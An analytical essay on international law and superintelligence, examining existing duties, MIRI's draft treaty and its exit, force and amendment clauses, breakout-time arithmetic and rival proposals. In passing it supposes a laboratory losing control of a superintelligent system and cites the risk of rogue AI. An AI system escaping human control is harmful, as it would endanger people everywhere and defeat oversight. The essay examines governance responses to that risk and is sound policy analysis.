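A government that allowed someone to build superintelligence recklessly might breach duties it already has. Lawyers could rely on these duties without waiting for a new norm, but most are not peremptory.

| Existing rule | Would reckless building breach it? | Is it peremptory? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on genocide and crimes against humanity | Very unlikely without intent to destroy a group or an attack on civilians | Yes |
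| Ban on aggression | Not by building alone, but using the system to attack another state could | Yes |
| Right to life | Possibly, if the state ignored a foreseeable threat | Disputed, and probably only the ban on arbitrary killing |
| Duty to prevent significant harm across borders | Possibly, if the duty covers harm from AI | Not on the Commission's list |
| Ban on irreversible environmental damage | Only if the system threatened such damage | According to the Inter-American Court, by four votes to three |

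The problem in the first two rows is the same as for nuclear weapons. The norms that are clearly peremptory forbid ways of treating people, so they would apply if a government used superintelligence for conquest or extermination, but not if a laboratory hoping to cure diseases accidentally lost control of its system. The genocide argument is weaker in the laboratory's case than for a nuclear attack, because a nuclear attacker at least intends to destroy something.

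The right to life goes further, because it requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In a 2018 general comment, the Human Rights Committee said this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats from companies and other private parties. It also said that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that using them would respect the right to life. That amounts to a conditional ban on one use of AI. But general comments are not binding, and this one did not deal with superintelligence.

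The right to life is not on the Commission's list, though the list is not exhaustive. The Committee has described the right as peremptory, and the ban on arbitrary killing is a strong candidate for that rank. But a reckless AI project would more likely breach the wider duty to guard against risk. That duty is not necessarily peremptory, just as the peremptory ban on crimes against humanity did not make the duty to investigate them peremptory.

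The duty to prevent harm across borders fits the danger better, since a state that loses control of a superintelligent system would endanger people everywhere. Courts have developed the duty mainly for environmental damage, so it is uncertain whether it covers non-environmental harm from software. The duty also requires a state to take reasonable measures in proportion to the risk, not to abstain from the activity. A state that has taken those measures may not be responsible even when harm occurs.

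The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has set a demanding standard of care for the climate. States must assess the risks thoroughly, use the best available science, take ambitious preventive measures, monitor the results and supervise companies. The court also treats people abroad as within a state's jurisdiction if damage that began on its territory violated their rights. Applied to AI, these duties could require safety assessments and strict licensing, and might forbid a particularly dangerous project. They would not forbid every attempt to build superintelligence, because a government could argue that it had taken enough care.

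Existing duties therefore support regulation more than a permanent ban, but they give other states grounds to complain before anything has gone wrong, for instance if a government refused to assess the risks at all.

### Binding states that never agreed

Peremptory rank would bind even states that had rejected the ban from the start. Binding them would be easier to justify if the norm came from very broad agreement among states than if a court had deduced it from the size of the danger.

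Hernández López (2025), in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, made a related argument about another part of the climate opinion, in which the majority recognized that nature has its own rights. She also wanted strong environmental protection, but thought that even an evolving interpretation of a treaty must respect what the parties consented to, and that a change this large required an amendment or a new treaty. This objection is stronger against a worldwide ban on a technology if a court imposes it without evidence that states have accepted it.

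Swazo and Islam reject consent as the foundation of peremptory norms. They rely on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought states have a duty to improve an international system in which each can endanger the rest. Under his principle of salience, once a significant number of states with a significant population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to follow it. The duty holds only if wider adoption would make the international order more legitimate.

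If a hundred states with most of the world's people banned superintelligence, then on Dworkin's view the other states would have a moral reason to comply even if they had never signed. This view is attractive because a government that refuses to be bound without its consent would be letting superintelligence put people's lives at risk without theirs.

But states outside the ban would dispute that it meets Dworkin's condition. They might argue that the ban would make the world less legitimate by denying them medicines or preserving the military advantage of countries already ahead. Swazo and Islam themselves draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that modern societies hold incompatible ideas of justice and have no forum for settling such disagreements. That makes it harder to say who could decide whether the condition had been met. Dworkin's principle is a better argument that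 governments should join a ban than that they are already bound by one.

Peremptory rank would also leave later generations less freedom than a treaty without an exit clause, which the parties can still repeal if they all agree. If the ban were peremptory and covered every design, even sixty states that all wanted to build a system with a proof of safety could not lawfully agree to build it until a new norm of the same rank allowed it. That much protection might be right if the proof could be wrong and the mistake would kill everyone, but it is harder to defend if the proof is sound and people are dying of diseases the system could cure.

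States also cannot make a ban peremptory simply by declaring it so in a treaty. Such a clause would be evidence of what the parties believed, and strong evidence if nearly every state ratified the treaty. But if the United States or China stayed outside the treaty, the clause by itself would bind them no more than the rest of the text.

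## The draft treaties against superintelligence: duration, exit and repeal

No existing rule forbids building superintelligence, so opponents of the technology have drafted treaties that would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with notes giving reasons and precedents. Calling it an agreement rather than a treaty makes no difference in international law.

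Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone do so on their territory. Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computing used for training. It prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train. People could keep using the AI systems they already have.

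### A permanent text with a temporary purpose

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and no article sets a condition for ending it, so as written it is a permanent ban. But Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Outside the treaty text, they suggest conditions that might have to be met first. Researchers would need a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

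Meeting these conditions would not end the ban, because they are not in the articles. They might still help a state that wanted to leave, which could cite the word "premature" in the title to support a plea of changed circumstances. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would help such a state more, since its preamble affirms the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". But parties that agreed to those words would plainly have foreseen that conditions might change, so the plea would probably fail.

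The earlier version also defines superintelligence by capability, as any AI whose abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that capable would be banned even if researchers had proved it harmless.

### Leaving on twelve months' notice

The draft's exit clause uses the supreme-interests wording that arms treaties have used since 1963. A party that decides to leave must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run inspections. Article XV of the earlier version has the same terms but names a different agency. The notice period is four times as long as the NPT's. But the clause is weaker than the NPT's in that the departing state need not notify the Security Council or explain which extraordinary events it has in mind, so the other parties would have no stated reasons to answer.

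During those twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, under control approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. These requirements are the draft's main innovation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The closest parallel is the proposal that states leaving the NPT return their imported nuclear equipment.

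A small country with a few clusters might comply, but the United States would have to give up nearly all its AI data centres under the supervision of a council on which China has a veto. A government leaving to build superintelligence would presumably refuse. The clause would then mainly give the other parties legal grounds to respond, because the departing state would be in breach while still a party.

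The council's voting rule makes this harder to enforce against the two strongest members. The council begins with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. The draft does not suspend the vote of a member that has given notice or is accused of a violation. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own facilities, or a finding against itself, throughout the notice period. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and willingness to act. Drafters could bar a member from voting on its own conduct, as the United Nations Charter does for some Security Council decisions about disputes.

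### Notice against breakout time

Some arithmetic shows why the surrender of chips matters more than the length of the notice. One H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format the earlier draft uses. If a large training run achieves about 40 percent of that, each chip performs roughly 4×10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 chips perform 4×10^19. The time a run would take is its total number of operations divided by this speed.

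| H100 chips the state still has | 10^24 operations (the draft's limit) | 10^26 operations | 5×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | about 2,500 years |

No one knows how much computing superintelligence would need, or whether more computing would be enough to produce it. The table shows only how quickly a state could complete training runs of a given size. These times would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, which would leave it at about a twenty-seventh after three years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

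Suppose a state with 100,000 chips gives a year's notice of withdrawal but keeps its chips. If it obeys the ban until it leaves, it can finish a run of 10^26 operations 29 days later. If it cheats and starts the run on the day it gives notice, it will finish eleven months before its membership ends. The notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare, but it does not slow the run. With only 1,000 chips, the same run would take eight years, provided the state cannot buy or make more.

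Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them, which might extend breakout time to a decade or more even while every state remained in the treaty. They decided against it because they believe inspectors can monitor chips and because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI. As a result, breakout time is short during membership, and the draft requires a state to lengthen it only when it leaves, when it has the least reason to cooperate.

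### Kill switches and other technical barriers

The notes to Article XV suggest ways to rely less on a state's cooperation, though the draft itself includes none of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

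The scenario *AI 2040* is a rival plan by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of AI. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One critique, also called *AI 2040*, describes a similar threat in the resulting stalemate, in which either country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out that threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. The first option would do enormous and immediate harm to Chinese citizens and companies. It also might not stop the United States, which could copy its models elsewhere beforehand and would already be ahead.

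The objection applies equally to the switches that MIRI's researchers suggest. It is somewhat weaker against chips that need regular approval, because a government would only have to stop renewing permission, which is politically easier than ordering destruction. But the departing state could stop renewing permission too, so both might still lose their chips. Technical barriers can lengthen breakout time without the departing state's help, but only if someone is willing to use them.

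### Duties that continue after exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that performance of the treaty had already created. Both rules are defaults, so a treaty can provide that some duties continue. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, for example, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, and foreign investors could still bring claims against it afterwards.

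A superintelligence treaty could therefore lawfully forbid a former party from building superintelligence for twenty years, or indefinitely. MIRI's draft does not clearly do so. Its duty to remove chips applies during the notice period, when the state is still a party. The notes describe a state that withdraws as giving up the right to AI infrastructure, but the article does not forbid that state from buying or making new chips later. It provides only that the other parties may still act against the former party. The draft would need another provision to create a duty that clearly continues after withdrawal.

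A state that left without removing its chips would be responsible for the breach, and the others could argue that it still had to finish the removal. Drafters could also provide that withdrawal takes effect only after inspectors certify the removal. This would stop a state from waiting out the year, but if the certifying body decided by consensus, one rival could refuse to certify and keep the state in the treaty forever.

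### States that never join

Article 34 prevents a treaty from binding outside states without their consent, but the parties can agree on how to treat those states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in these chemicals with non-parties. An AI treaty could similarly require its parties to refuse chips to states that stayed out.

MIRI's draft goes further than this in places. It describes a non-party as acting "in violation of" the agreement's articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty it has not joined. If a non-party trained a system with 10^25 operations, it would exceed the agreement's limit but breach no duty under the agreement. The parties would need another legal basis for complaint, such as the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

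Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join the treaty as a state without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Could the clause on force make the treaty void?

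Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that a state or another actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A party should use them as a last resort, keep harm to civilians low where practical, explain its purpose publicly and stop when the threat ends. It may not use them to gain territory or change a government. It does not need prior approval, but the council reviews the action afterwards.

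The clause cannot create a right to use force against a state that never joined. The draft relies on self-defence, which it says "may require pre-emptive actions". But the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that is still developing. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that it said would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

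Supporters of the clause could answer that superintelligence is different because it might be too late for anyone to act once it existed. If they are right about the danger, waiting for an armed attack would be absurd. But governments disagree about that danger, and a rule that let each judge it alone would also protect a government that exaggerated the risk to cripple a rival's industry. States have used force on their own judgment of a danger, including in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, but that does not make it lawful.

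A clause authorizing unlawful force would also void the whole treaty, including the limits on training and the inspections, if it conflicted with the peremptory ban on aggression. Bombing another state's territory is a standard example of aggression. The draft provides that Protective Actions are not aggression if they meet its requirements, but the parties cannot change a peremptory norm by agreeing not to call an act aggression.

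A court would probably try to avoid finding the treaty void. The International Law Commission advises reading treaties as consistent with peremptory norms wherever possible, so judges might interpret Article XII as allowing only force that the UN Charter already permits. They might also find that one small strike was unlawful but not serious enough to be aggression. Still, a state that wanted to leave could argue that the treaty had never been valid, and that it therefore didn't have to give a year's notice or surrender its chips.

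Consent gives the parties a stronger basis for using force against one another. The African Union's founding act of 2000, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the assembly of member states must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII of the draft treaty lets any single party decide. Article XV also depends on a state's consent to be bombed surviving its withdrawal, which is doubtful.

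Scher and colleagues recognize that a treaty could leave the use of force unmentioned, as comparable treaties often do. They included it because they regard deterrence as central and hoped to limit abuse. Their reasoning is sound as strategy, but publicly threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Adding that every Protective Action must comply with the Charter would remove most of the risk to the treaty. The treaty would then deter less, because the Security Council could not authorize a strike if a permanent member vetoed it.

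### Who may change or repeal the ban

Article XIV gives the Executive Council the power to amend the agreement. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The council must send those parties its own proposals with an explanation. An amendment takes effect when all council members agree. With a two-member council, the United States and China could together tighten the ban, loosen it or in effect repeal it for everyone.

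This is lawful if the other parties accept it when they join, because the Vienna Convention's rules on amendment are only defaults. Members of the United Nations have also agreed in advance that an amendment to the Charter binds all of them. But two thirds of the members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, must approve and ratify such an amendment. MIRI's draft requires no vote or ratification outside the treaty's own council. The notes to Article XIV mention "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only two governments.

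A country outside the council that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to place its chips under control approved by the same council. The agreement provides for a review conference every three years, to which the council must invite every party. The conference would assess how the agreement was working but would have no stated power to change it. By comparison, any one of 26 states can stop a change to the Antarctic mining ban from entering into force.

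The council may add members, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes it as consisting of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that it is flexible and reflects where power over AI lies. They compare it to the IAEA's governing board, though that board has 35 members.

The earlier draft was more representative. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. If the members could not reach consensus within 24 hours on a change to the technical limits, a majority of those voting would decide. The United States or China could have lost such a vote, which would have made the treaty harder for either to accept. The later draft gives each a veto and gives other countries less say.

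The veto also affects the training limits, which can change without an amendment. The technical body's director may change them immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change needs the council's approval. One member can therefore stop the limits from being relaxed too early, or from being tightened when better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. If some banned research continued, the permitted runs could produce more capable models each year while the two governments argued over the limits.

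The draft lets later generations repeal the ban, but the decision would not be broadly accountable. A new US president and a new Chinese leader could lift the ban without any other country's consent. If either refused, even all the other countries together could not lift it. A major change to a treaty would normally also go to the US Senate, but the draft makes an amendment effective as soon as the council agrees.

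### How other proposals would end

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a worldwide compute cap, a ban on AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computing. Parties to such a treaty could relax it gradually by raising the cap. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that raising a cap far enough has the same effect as ending the agreement. A treaty can therefore remain in force forever even though its main restriction no longer limits anyone.

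*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would use the time to build international institutions and a science of safe AI, though nobody knows whether the science would be ready in time. Twenty years is close to Jefferson's nineteen, and a ban of that length meets his objection better than a permanent one does.

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors proposed a treaty that would let developers train systems above a set amount of computing only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit each project and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. There would be no general ban to lift, since each project would continue or stop according to its audit. The treaty would fail if auditors could not recognize a dangerous system in time, which is the main reason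 MIRI's researchers want to stop earlier.

The best-known call for a prohibition is a short public statement of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. This wording would let governments keep the ban even after both conditions were met. The second condition gives later generations a say, rather than leaving the decision to scientists alone. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or whether the public means people in one country or everywhere.

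Finke treats the end of the agreement as the main design problem. None of the treaties he reviewed, which include the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lists specific achievements that would end it for everyone. He compares possible conditions for ending the agreement by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. Progress in safety research scores highest for accuracy but is hard to measure. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether anyone has solved the problem. Having no condition is also easy to verify, but it preserves little sovereignty and the ban might outlast the danger.

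He therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This leaves the hard question to people who will know more, but a deadlock would be risky. The parties must agree to extend the term, so a state that wanted to build superintelligence could reject every proposed condition and wait for it to expire. The Antarctic ban has a safer default because it continues until states agree on a replacement. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems unlikely, a chosen group of parties could decide. This would reduce the problem but raise the same questions about consent as MIRI's council.

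Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He imagines an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, he notes, so the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead. His short notice period protects states that leave, unlike MIRI's longer one, which protects those that stay. A state that cheated during Finke's notice period could complete four training runs of 10^26 operations with 100,000 H100s.

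Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. This example is weak support because any party could end the treaty from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

### Does the institute's draft have an exit plan?

Some supporters of the rival plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 object that MIRI's draft has no exit plan, meaning a way to end the halt safely. They fear that governments or companies will abandon a halt lasting decades, and report that such halts often broke down in their simulated crises. They would use the delay to study increasingly capable AI systems under strict controls. They also think that banning so much AI research would slow the safety research needed to end the halt.

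Defenders of the draft answer that the council is the exit plan, because it can raise the limits once researchers produce credible evidence that they can build a system safely. They think writing the tests now would be false precision, since later officials will understand the technology better. They also argue that the two approaches differ less than critics suppose, because a council that began approving carefully controlled projects would be doing what the critics want.

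The draft does contain a legal way to end the halt, as its defenders say, but it is only a procedure. The articles do not require the council to consider any evidence, specify what evidence it should consider, or provide for a deadlock. The rival plan has a similar gap. The critique *AI 2040* argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor computing but has no real procedure for making decisions.

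The stronger part of the objection is that the ban might prevent the experiments needed to meet a condition for ending it, such as a long record of solving alignment problems. The draft lets the technical body authorize larger training runs for safety evaluations, but either council member can veto them. Whether the halt could ever end might depend on how generously the body used that exception. Scher and colleagues would accept slower progress because they doubt that anyone can safely use more capable AI to solve alignment.

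### Who wants the ban to last forever?

Few proposals for a superintelligence treaty are meant to be permanent. MIRI's researchers write about ensuring that superintelligence will benefit humanity "when eventually developed". *A Narrow Path* and the October 2025 statement also allow for a ban to end.

Finke cites a 2023 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for the view that humanity should never develop some levels of AI. But Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which organized the October 2025 statement supporting a prohibition that governments could lift. The American protest group Stop AI demands a permanent ban, but as a campaign slogan rather than a treaty text. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully control a superintelligent system. If he is right, a ban conditional on proof of control would be permanent even if its text didn't say so.

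### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no treaty prohibits superintelligence, and Finke writes that efforts to reach an international agreement limiting AI are at a very early stage. He reports that the heads of the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft directly. It proposes that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, notify each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together before negotiating binding limits and inviting other countries to join.
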